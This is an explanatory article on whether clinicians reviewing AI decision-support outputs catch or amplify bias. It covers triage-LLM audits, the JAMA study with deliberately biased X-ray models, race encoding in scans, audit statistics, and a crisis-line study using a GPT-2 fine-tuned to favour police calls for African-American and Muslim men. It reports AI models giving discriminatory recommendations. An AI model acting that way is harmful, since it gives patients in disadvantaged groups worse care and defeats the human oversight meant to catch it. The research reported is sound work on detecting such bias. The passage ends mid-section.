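# Why human review of automated decisions can miss bias, and why reviewers defer to machines

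## The safeguard and the argument against it

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person can check, change or reject what the system produces. Checking a single decision, such as one about a patient or a job applicant, is commonly called human review. Most of the systems under review are decision-support systems, which give a person a prediction, a score or a recommendation and leave the final decision to that person. Doctors, insurers, recruiters, lenders, judges and child welfare staff all use them.

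Many laws and hospital policies treat the human reviewer as a protection against discrimination. The concern is algorithmic bias, a systematic difference between groups in a system's errors or recommendations that the facts of the cases do not justify. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor, describes human involvement as an increasingly expected safeguard against such bias but warns that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes. Some critics go further, arguing that reviewers often follow the machine when it is wrong and have biases of their own, so review can leave discrimination unchanged or make it worse. Experiments and records from real deployments provide mixed evidence on this argument.

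### What a reviewer does

Emergency triage is a good example. Most American emergency departments sort arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1, for patients who need an immediate life-saving intervention, to level 5, for stable patients who will probably need no hospital resources. Suppose a 50-year-old woman comes in with chest discomfort, and a language model recommends level 3 based on her vital signs and the nurse's notes. The nurse can accept level 3, move her up to level 2, or set the recommendation aside and assess her from scratch. A decision that differs from the recommendation is an override. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, says this kind of work changes the clinician's role from decision-maker to reviewer, with the clinician as the "final filter".

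To review well, the nurse must be willing to disagree, but must also notice a cue that something is wrong, perhaps a pallor that nobody wrote down, and judge whether it outweighs the recommendation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats this monitoring as a signal detection task, the psychologists' term for picking out a meaningful cue among many that mean nothing. Bad interfaces, too little time and gaps in training make the cue easier to miss. The nurse can fail either by letting a wrong level stand or by replacing a right level with a wrong one.

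Bias is harder to spot because it is a pattern across many patients, and the nurse sees one at a time. The nurse cannot tell at the bedside that a man with the same notes would have got level 2. Still, a reviewer can reduce bias without seeing the pattern. If the nurse catches wrong levels wherever they occur, and most of them are given to women, women gain most from the review.

The case for review rests largely on that possibility. Practitioners interviewed for *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* said that medical models in poorer countries often rely on data from rich ones, and that their predictions may be biased or clinically irrelevant without a local expert to check them. BMJ Future Health (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before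 anyone acts on them.

### Bias in medical language models, 2025 and 2026

Review has discrimination to catch only if the system discriminates. For large language models, which produce text in reply to a prompt after training on very large amounts of text, auditors usually test this by taking a clinical case, changing only the patient's race, sex, income or housing, and comparing the recommendations. (When researchers put written or pictured cases before human participants, in place of real people who need treatment, the experiment is a vignette study.)

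In 2025 Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models directed Black, unhoused and LGBTQIA+ patients more often to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment, and recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar tendency toward mental health referrals in stomach and bowel cases. Across ten models, the odds of such a referral were 1.63 times as high for unhoused Black patients, and 1.49 times as high for low-income patients, as for patients with no sociodemographic description.

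Triage audits from 2026 show that bias varies widely between models. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five models on 9,346 pairs of cases built from a Boston hospital's records. The cases in each pair differed only in the patient's gender and first name, yet the models gave them different triage levels in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 assigned the less urgent level to the woman 2.15 times as often as to the man, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 1.34 times as often. Two models were near parity, and Nemotron-3-Super, which changed its answers most often, assigned the less urgent level to the man slightly more often.

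Bias can also run in an unexpected direction. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and white men 3.05 on identical presentations, so white men would have waited longest. This is the opposite of the usual disparities in American healthcare, so a nurse who had learnt to watch for the neglect of minority patients would be looking for the wrong error. Two of the seven models audited, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed no significant difference by race or sex.

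Telling a model to ignore such details is not enough either. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave ten models that instruction for children's triage, then added one line about race, insurance, housing or a similar detail. The triage level still changed in 16.02% of comparisons for the basic version of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and in 5.27% for a version the team had trained further on triage cases.

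These percentages need careful interpretation because a language model can change its answer even when the case stays the same. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, re-ran identical cases on six models and found that 2.5% to 23.7% of repeat pairs disagreed. They also showed that, for a yes-or-no action, a real demographic effect adds only its square to the expected rate of changed answers. If a patient's race moves the chance of an opioid prescription by 10 percentage points, the expected rate of changed answers rises by only 1 point. A high rate can therefore be mostly noise, and a real effect can go unnoticed when the rate is low.

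By that standard, the audits vary in quality. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) found that adding a demographic description changed 20.3% of answers to medical exam questions across six models, but it did not compare that figure with the models' ordinary instability, and its method could put a description of a 45-year-old before a question about a newborn. The direction of the changes is better evidence. Random instability would move men and women toward the less urgent level equally often, so DeepSeek's ratio of 2.15 to 1 is hard to attribute to noise.

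The strongest null result comes from *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), which tested 17 models in 24 configurations. It compared each patient with a white man who had the same case, using the same random seed. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and every difference in rated pain was equivalent to zero within one point on a ten-point scale. Young and Matthews were less sure about opioids because their smaller first study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. On dental X-rays, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, found shifts in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all smaller than 6% of one step on the rating scale. They did not test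 whether the recommendations were accurate, so they call the result sensitivity to demographic cues rather than bias.

It seems that some medical models are biased on some tasks, that others are not detectably so, and that a hospital cannot tell which kind it has without testing its own. If the test finds bias, Levartovsky and colleagues' answer is that clinicians must remain vigilant. Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), who looked for sociodemographic bias in nursing care plans generated by large language models, call for robust human oversight. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* describes an attempt to have a second AI agent correct the bias of the first. Bias remained in some categories, and the paper concludes that "human clinicians must remain the ultimate safeguard".

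Bai and colleagues' own data give some reason to doubt the remedy. They had GPT-4 write 9,600 nursing plans for the same incident and found that the content varied with the patient's income, education and age, though age may justify some of the variation. Yet when senior nurses rated 500 of the plans individually, the average score was 4.47 out of 5. The nurses were rating quality and had not been told to look for bias, but most reviewers are in the same position.

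Changing the input can sometimes prevent bias better than a reviewer could. In their gender-swap audit, Young and Matthews removed name, age and gender from the cases, and Gemini 3 Flash's rate of changed answers fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, about what noise alone would produce. But age can't always be removed, because triage staff need to know how old a patient is. When the cases kept the patient's age, DeepSeek still disfavored women by a ratio of 1.25 to 1.

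### The argument in steps

The argument against relying on review runs as follows.

1. The system is biased: its errors or recommendations differ between groups without justification.
2. The reviewer defers to the system, or shares its bias, or adds a bias of the reviewer's own.
3. Review therefore leaves the disparity in place or widens it. (A disparity is the measured gap between groups in errors, recommendations or decisions.)

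Green (2022) makes a version of this argument about the public sector in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues make one about medicine in a *Lancet* Viewpoint that Pakenham-Walsh (2026) summarises.

Step 2 combines claims that need separate evidence. One is about deference, or automation bias, which is the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Researchers call following bad advice an error of commission, and failing to act because no alert came an error of omission. A nurse who accepts level 3 for a patient whose heart tracing points to a heart attack makes an error of commission. A nurse who never considers sepsis because the software that normally warns of it gave no alert makes an error of omission. Omissions matter a good deal for discrimination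 because a system that under-serves a group often does so by failing to flag its members, which leaves the reviewer with no alert to disagree with.

A reviewer who shares a system's bias may miss its errors without deferring to it, because the wrong answer looks right to them. In their review of the human evidence on pain, Young and Matthews cite an experiment in which half of the white medical trainees accepted false claims about how Black and white bodies differ. Those trainees gave a Black patient's pain a lower rating. A clinician with such beliefs would see nothing to correct in a model that undertreats Black patients. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out the irony that developers build many of these systems to improve on flawed human judgment, and institutions then appoint the same humans to oversee them.

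A reviewer can also bring in a bias that the system lacks, for instance through selective adherence, which means following automated advice when it agrees with one's own beliefs or preferences and rejecting it when it does not. The term appears in the title of a 2022 article by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc on decisions in the public sector. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, warns of the same habit in clinicians but calls it confirmation bias. For example, a nurse who suspects that patients from one neighbourhood exaggerate might accept every low-priority recommendation for them and question the high-priority ones, which would make the decisions biased even if the system were even-handed.

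Some reviewers show algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject or discount automated advice even when following it would give better results. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, lists it alongside automation bias as a reason why human intervention can worsen a system's results, since some reviewers accept the system's output blindly and others reject it on principle. Aversion protects people from discrimination when the system is more biased than the reviewer, but when the system is fair, aversion exposes them to the reviewer's own prejudices.

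Even if steps 1 and 2 are true, step 3 does not follow without numbers. A nurse who defers half the time still corrects half of the errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* notes documented cases in which operators caught a system's mistakes. Whether the disparity shrinks or grows depends on how often reviewers correct errors, how often they introduce new ones, and for whom.

### How review changes the gap between groups

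Two rates describe the reviewer. The catch rate, c, is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The wrongful override rate, f, is the share of the system's correct outputs that the reviewer replaces with a wrong decision. If e is the model's error rate, then for any group g, using that group's own values of e, c and f:

error after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The term e(1 − c) represents the model's errors that the reviewer misses, and (1 − e)f represents the errors that the reviewer introduces.

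Suppose the model is wrong for 10% of patients in group A and 20% in group B. With 1,000 patients in each group, it makes 100 errors in A and 200 in B. If reviewers catch half of the errors in each group and never override a correct decision, 50 errors remain in A and 100 in B. The gap in error rates falls from 10 percentage points to 5, but patients in group B are still twice as likely to suffer an error.

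If reviewers instead catch 60% of the errors in group A and only 10% in group B, 40 errors remain in A and 180 in B, and the gap grows to 14 points. If they catch 50% in both groups but wrongly override 1% of correct outputs in A and 10% in B, they add 9 errors to the 50 left in A and 80 to the 100 left in B.

| Catch rate, A and B | Wrongful override rate, A and B | Error in A | Error in B | Gap |
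|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Model alone | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 50% and 50% | 0% and 0% | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| 60% and 10% | 0% and 0% | 4% | 18% | 14 points |
| 50% and 50% | 1% and 10% | 5.9% | 18% | 12.1 points |

In all these scenarios, review lowers the error rate in both groups. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would record a success each time, including in the two scenarios where the gap between the groups widened. Whether lower error rates for everyone make up for a wider gap is a moral question.

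The formula can be rewritten as f + e(1 − c − f). If reviewers have the same catch rate and the same wrongful override rate for both groups, subtracting one group's error from the other's cancels the first f, and the gap after review equals the model's gap multiplied by (1 − c − f). That multiplier cannot exceed 1. Equal deference can therefore preserve the model's gap in errors, but review can widen that gap only if the reviewers' rates differ between groups.

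A doctor who is equally conscientious with every patient may still catch fewer of the model's mistakes in one group, because the signs of an illness can be fainter or less familiar there. The result for the patient is the same as if the doctor were prejudiced, but the remedy would be training and better information, whereas prejudice would need a different one.

Wrongful overrides deserve as much attention as missed errors, particularly when the system is good. Review lowers a group's error rate only if the reviewer creates fewer errors than they remove. This means (1 − e)f must be smaller than ec, where e is the model's error rate, c is the share of its errors the reviewer catches, and f is the share of its correct decisions the reviewer wrongly overrides. With a catch rate of 50%, the break-even wrongful override rate is 12.5% in group B, where the model is wrong a fifth of the time, and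 about 5.6% in group A, where it is wrong a tenth of the time. At the same catch rate, a more accurate model therefore has a lower break-even rate.

The formula simplifies by treating all errors as equal, although sending a heart attack patient to the waiting room is worse than seeing a sprain patient too early. It also assumes that somebody knows the right answer, which is plausible for a biopsy but much less so for a mental health referral.

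### Two meanings of "amplify"

People who say that human review amplifies discrimination may mean that the disparity in the reviewed decisions is larger than the model alone would have produced, or that it is larger than the person would have produced without the model. Either claim can be true when the other is false.

In the earlier example, reviewers halved the model's errors in both groups, to 5% in group A and 10% in group B. If the same clinicians, working unaided, would have made errors for 12% of patients in group A and 15% in group B, their own gap would have been 3 points. The gap after review is 5 points, which is narrower than the model's 10 but wider than the clinicians' 3. Review has reduced the model's bias, but errors are still more unequal between the groups than they were before the clinic used the model, even though both groups have fewer of them.

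Review can also widen the model's gap and still leave a narrower one than the clinicians would have produced unaided. Suppose the reviewers with unequal catch rates, who left errors of 4% and 18%, would have had error rates of 10% and 30% without the model. Their gap is 14 points with the model and would have been 20 without it. The arrangement would look like a failure if compared only with the model, but like progress if compared only with the unaided clinicians.

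The right comparison depends on the question. A regulator who wants to know whether review protects people from a biased system should compare the reviewed decisions with the model alone. A hospital deciding whether to introduce the system at all should compare them with its clinicians' current decisions, and should not assume that those are fair. In the pain literature that Young and Matthews review, 56% of the men and 45% of the women in one group of emergency patients with similar pain scores received an opioid. Each case of human review, in medicine or elsewhere, needs both comparisons.

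That requires the right records. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* advises clinics to record the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, and to count changes from correct to incorrect as well as corrections. The same review describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients, and their biopsy recommendations were 69.8% accurate before the AI's advice and 69.2% after it. An average that barely changes may mean that the advice changed few decisions or that corrections and new mistakes cancelled out, and only case-by-case records can show which happened. Broken down by patient group, the initial decisions provide the person-alone baseline and the AI results provide the model-alone baseline. Without the clinicians' unaided decisions, a study can still show whether clinicians reduced the model's disparity, but not whether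 patients would have been treated more equally without the model.

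## Hospital diagnosis with a deliberately biased model

In December 2023, *JAMA* published a randomized vignette study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan. Clinicians diagnosed some patients with advice from deliberately biased models and others without any model. The study therefore has a baseline for how clinicians perform alone, which many studies of human review lack.

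The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states. The survey presented nine cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer keep blood oxygen or carbon dioxide at safe levels. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinician then judged how likely each of three diseases was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. According to The Hospitalist, the first two cases came without AI, the next six came with a model's predictions, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six AI cases used a standard model, and the other three used a biased one.

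### The biases and the heatmaps

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists three biased models. One always gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, and another always gave patients with a body mass index of 30 or more a high likelihood of heart failure. The third always predicted COPD when the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray, which is closer to a technical quirk than to discrimination. Each clinician saw only one of these models, and its predictions for the other two diseases were standard.

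About half of the clinicians also saw each prediction explained by a heatmap, a colored overlay that marks the parts of the X-ray that most affected the model's output. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. The study tested whether such a review would expose a bias.

To create the age bias, the researchers trained a model to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The model's heatmaps highlighted the collarbones, ribs and spine, where low bone density is a sign of old age. Pneumonia is a lung infection, so a heatmap that highlights bone should look wrong to any clinician. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice this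 and stop relying on the model.

### What happened to accuracy

Accuracy here means the share of all the clinicians' judgments that were correct.

| What the clinician saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | Baseline (accuracy between 68.3% and 77.8%) |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
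| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

In 1,000 judgments, clinicians would make 270 mistakes on their own, 383 with the biased model and 361 with the biased model and its heatmap. The heatmap's apparent benefit of 2.3 points (2.2 from the rounded figures) was not statistically significant. Its interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the study can't rule out a useful effect, since 7.2 points would be nearly two thirds of the accuracy lost with the biased model. The study does rule out, fairly convincingly, a full recovery in which clinicians would see the highlighted bones, discard the prediction and return to their usual accuracy.

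AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, so many may not have been looking for such bias. The study doesn't show whether telling them beforehand would have helped.

Most of the lost accuracy was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom the clinician correctly judges not to have it. This was expected, since every built-in bias made the model predict a disease too readily. The clinicians' mistakes were therefore mainly errors of commission. A model that overlooks heart failure in women would instead give sick patients a low score. Jabbour's co-author Jenna Wiens raised this concern, because a model trained on records in which doctors underdiagnosed women could learn to associate being female with low risk. The experiment did not test this case,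 and none of its three biases involved race or sex.

The study also did not measure a gap between demographic groups, but its averages allow a rough estimate. Suppose a hospital used the age-biased model, patients under 80 got the benefit of standard predictions, and clinicians working alone would have been 73% accurate for both age groups. Accuracy would rise to 75.9% for the younger patients and fall to 61.7% for the older ones, a gap of 14.2 points. Adding heatmaps would raise both figures slightly, to 77.4% and 63.9%, but the gap would still be 13.5 points. These figures are only an illustration, because the study's averages pool three different biases.

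On those assumptions, the biased model would amplify discrimination compared with the clinicians alone. To compare the result with the model alone, we would need to know the model's accuracy on the same cases, because clinicians who were right 61.7% of the time may have been correcting many of its errors.

The cases were also vignettes in a web survey. A clinician at the bedside can re-examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and a wrong diagnosis has consequences, all of which might make people more careful. But an editorial published with the study warned that time pressure on the ward would probably make automation bias worse. The participants had a median age of 34, younger than clinicians in general. Specialists who read X-rays all day might have found the heatmaps more useful.

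There is also some evidence from real care, though it concerns a different technology. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a study of 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya that used a language model. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. If every recommendation that stayed out of the notes counts as a correction, the clinicians caught about 42%. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events attributed to the system. So clinicians let through a lot of bad advice in real care as well as in a survey, but this does not necessarily cause patients measurable harm.

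### Why a heatmap can miss a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in a model's training data without being a medical reason for it. In the *JAMA* study, the shortcut was visible in the heatmap, but clinicians still followed the prediction, either because they missed the shortcut or because they gave it too little weight. Jabbour explains that a clinician has to understand both the heatmap and what it means. A physician who sees highlighted ribs has to work out that the model is responding to bone density, that bone density tracks age, and that the model is using age as a proxy for pneumonia. The physician could easily assume instead that the model had found something subtle.

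Ordinary shortcuts can be harder to see than this one, because a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the model but not what the model detected there. For example, a model that predicts heart failure might highlight the heart. An enlarged heart is a legitimate sign of the disease, but the same part of the image may also contain cues to the patient's sex. The heatmap could look equally reassuring whether the model was using the heart's size or lowering the score because the patient was a woman.

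The map itself may also mislead. *Feature salience* (2026) concludes from experiments with watermarks and image lightness that explanations depend on how salient a feature is, not on how informative it is for the task. The map could therefore highlight a bright or high-contrast structure that has little to do with the diagnosis.

Some shortcuts have no single location. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) deliberately trained Alzheimer's disease classifiers on brain scans with a skewed mix of sex or race so that they would learn those shortcuts. When a model relies on the background in standard test images, such as birds photographed against land or water, a heatmap clearly highlights it. The heatmaps for the brain scans were less clear. The researchers had to rank image regions by importance to find the ones associated with the shortcut, and people could not see anything meaningful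 in those regions. A follow-up paper, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), presents a method meant to locate shortcuts even when people cannot see the signal. This looks more promising than asking a doctor to inspect one heatmap, but it is designed for people who test models, and they must decide beforehand which attribute to look for.

### Race in scans that look race-neutral

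The best-known invisible cue is race. Radiologists had generally assumed that they could not tell a patient's race from a scan, and that reading scans was therefore race-neutral. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed that neural networks can be trained to predict patients' self-reported race from images. The networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. AUC is the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen member of a group higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

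The team then tried to find out how the networks identified race. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses predicted it with an AUC of 0.61 at best. Removing the brightest pixels, where bone shows up, barely affected the networks' performance. They usually performed nearly as well with one ninth of an image, and covering the areas that heatmaps marked as important still left an AUC of at least 0.67. Networks could even identify race from images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. A reviewer can't check for a cue like that, and a heatmap that pointed to one spot would be misleading.

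Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, compared how well radiologists and a machine could infer race from chest X-rays. Three board-certified radiologists reviewed 480 X-rays and did only marginally better than chance. A simple classifier identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78 using the internal representation of CheXzero, a model that had not been trained to recognize race.

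The same team compared diagnoses on 666 X-rays from a Stanford dataset. CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, but it had larger gaps by sex, age and race in underdiagnosis, the rate at which sick patients are called healthy. On these images, a radiologist who deferred to the model could introduce a disparity they would not have produced alone. The study did not have the radiologists review the model's answers, so it could not measure how often they would have deferred.

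Research since 2022 indicates that much of the signal models use to predict race from medical images may have little to do with the body. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, review work showing that the angle from which staff took the X-ray is a major contributor, and that an image's distribution of gray levels can reveal race even without any anatomy. *RadDiff* (2026), which compared X-rays of White and Asian patients, attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors that happen to vary with race. In heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks relied mostly on areas outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and image artifacts. Models also don't predict race equally well from every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*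 found that models using ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex well but race much less accurately, and that the race predictions carried over poorly to other institutions.

Models can also learn a patient's race or ethnicity from data other than images. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that vital signs alone can be enough. Removing race from a patient's record therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can't infer it.

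A diagnostic model may have access to a patient's race without using it. When Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose disease and then tested how much racial information it retained, the AUC for predicting race was 0.64, far below what networks reach when trained to predict race. They also cite earlier research in which the underdiagnosis of Black patients tended to disappear once the analysis accounted for age, sex and the mix of diseases. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the race AUC at a second hospital from 0.623 to 0.593 with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. The average difference in diagnostic performance between racial groups shrank slightly at that hospital but grew slightly at the first, so it is hard to say that cropping made diagnosis fairer.

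Other results suggest that models do use some of what they encode. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) found that models which encoded demographic attributes more strongly tended to have larger fairness gaps. That is a correlation, but Askari and Golnari (2026) intervened in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* by erasing the sex, race and age information that a simple linear classifier could read from a model's representation of a chest X-ray. The gaps in underdiagnosis between age groups shrank, which is better evidence that the erased information had contributed to them.

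The largest recent comparison points to a more mundane cause of racial gaps, the threshold for calling an image positive. A diagnostic model gives each image a score, and the hospital's software calls the image positive if the score reaches the threshold. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals that recorded race. Within each hospital, no model was significantly better at ranking sick patients above healthy ones in one racial group than in another. But at one hospital, 107 of the models had significantly different false positive rates between racial groups, with a median difference of 12 false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other hospital, 54 models did, with a median difference of 6.

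If one group's scores run higher overall, a shared threshold gives that group more false alarms even though the model separates sick from healthy equally well in every group. The pattern also appeared when the part of the model that turns an image into numbers had random settings and no training, so it doesn't require a network that has learned to recognize race. A hospital could address the problem by examining each group's threshold before retraining anything. A radiologist who looked at one alarm with its heatmap could not tell that the patient's group was getting too many alarms.

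### Newer explanations

Nobody seems to have directly replicated the *JAMA* study. The closest later studies change the specialty, the task or the type of explanation, but they also find that wrong advice makes clinicians less accurate. In an experiment where each dermatologist made 24 classifications, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that correct advice raised accuracy by 3% and incorrect advice lowered it by 7%. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 63% to 65%.

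The evidence on whether explanations help is less clear. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with its predictions, then to 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps, but the second increase was not significant. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) tested several kinds of explanation on 33 physicians, who preferred a written report combined with a box drawn around the finding. Across all the methods, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses, so the explanations physicians prefer may not be the ones that protect them from error.

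Some studies have found that explanations help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes a study that varied whether the system's recommendations were right or wrong. Clinicians who saw explanations were better at accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones than clinicians who saw none. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* also reports a benefit, in an experiment where radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. A radiologist who is pointed to a lesion can look at that spot and decide whether it is there, but there is no spot to check for whether a model scores women too low. Explanations could therefore help reviewers catch individual mistakes but do little against discrimination.

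Even this is partly conjecture, because few of these studies built a demographic bias into the model. Senior radiologists in a 2026 survey, *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), named bias in training data as a primary concern, and the survey leaves the question of whether explanations can reveal it to future work. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) takes a harder line. It cites evidence that explanations can make users worse at detecting errors, and argues for verifying what a system does in preference to explaining it. (Another proposed remedy keeps the model as it is and changes how its advice is worded.)

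### Why one case is not enough

Checking a model for discrimination means counting outcomes across far more cases than one clinician sees. Suppose a biased model misses heart failure in 10% of men who have it and 20% of women who have it, while a fair model misses it in 15% of both. A clinician who initially thinks a model is equally likely to be biased or fair, and then learns that it missed heart failure in one woman, should raise the probability of bias from 50% to only 57%, which is too weak to justify a complaint.

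Seeing more patients reveals the bias only slowly. Suppose the clinician sees four patients a week with confirmed heart failure, two men and two women. Over four weeks that makes eight of each, and the model will miss on average 1.6 of the women and 0.8 of the men. These counts vary so much by chance that in about 42% of four-week periods the clinician will see at least as many missed men as missed women, so even a careful doctor who kept a record could reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong.

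The number of cases that a proper test needs follows from a standard formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two miss rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the model is in fact fair, the number of confirmed cases in each group must be about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With miss rates of 10% and 20%, the sample needed in each group is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 men and 200 women. At two of each per week, an audit of one clinician would need 100 weeks of records, almost two years. Pooling the records of 50 such clinicians would provide 100 men and 100 women every week, which would be enough in about two weeks.

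The wait is longer when one group is small. If disadvantaged patients made up only a tenth of the same clinician's cases and the two miss rates stayed the same, the wait would be well over four years.

Human review can make a disparity harder to find. If clinicians catch half of the model's misses in both sexes, a test on the final decisions has to distinguish miss rates of 5% and 10%. This requires more than 430 confirmed cases of each sex, over twice as many as a test on the model's original outputs. An auditor will therefore find out sooner whether the model is biased by testing those outputs than by testing the decisions that clinicians signed.

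Pooling records does not remove every difficulty. A patient whose heart failure went unnoticed may go home and never become a confirmed case, which hides exactly the errors the audit is meant to find. Lotfinia and colleagues also describe two statistical problems. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups will be above zero even when a model treats all groups equally, because each group's figure comes from a limited number of patients. Several scans of one patient are not independent, so counting each image as a separate patient can produce false differences. Running 20 comparisons on a fair model at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average.

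Each hospital also has to do this for itself. Lotfinia and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that developers had corrected to be fair on one dataset were not consistently fair on new ones. Sebin and Karaman Sebin would make the developer and the hospital jointly responsible for tracking errors by patient group. The hospital would restrict or withdraw the model if errors exceeded limits set in advance. They concede that there is little evidence so far that such governance reduces harm to patients.

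## Racially biased advice on a mental health crisis line

The biases Jabbour's team built into their models did not involve race. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested a model biased by race and religion, and also varied the wording of the model's advice. The participants were 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada and 516 people without clinical expertise.

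Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Every call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and the participant had to choose between sending medical help and calling the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. Both mistakes are dangerous, since a violent man can hurt medical staff and a police response can put a nonviolent patient at risk.

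The researchers randomly assigned race and religion to the summaries. The same emergency could involve a white man for one participant and an African-American man for another, and the man was either Muslim or had no stated religion. The facts of the cases therefore cannot justify a gap between the groups, so the researchers could measure a disparity without knowing which calls needed the police.

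### Five groups and a model trained to be biased

One group of participants decided without any AI. The other four saw the output of a biased or unbiased language model, presented as either a prescriptive recommendation or a descriptive flag. In the recommendation groups, participants read what the model advised, for example that it "thinks you should call for police help". In the flag groups, they read only that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence. When the model favored medical help, the recommendation groups saw that advice and the flag groups saw no flag. Each of the five groups had 79 to 102 clinicians and 94 to 114 non-experts.

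To create the biased model, the team fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by training it further on 2,000 short sentences. GPT-2 had learned from 8 million web pages, but this small addition was enough to make it recommend calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. According to MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, participants did not know which model they had, or even that the advice could be biased.

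The results are odds ratios, which divide one group's odds of a police call by another's. The odds are the probability of a call divided by the probability of no call. A ratio of 1 means no disparity. If clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of African-American men.

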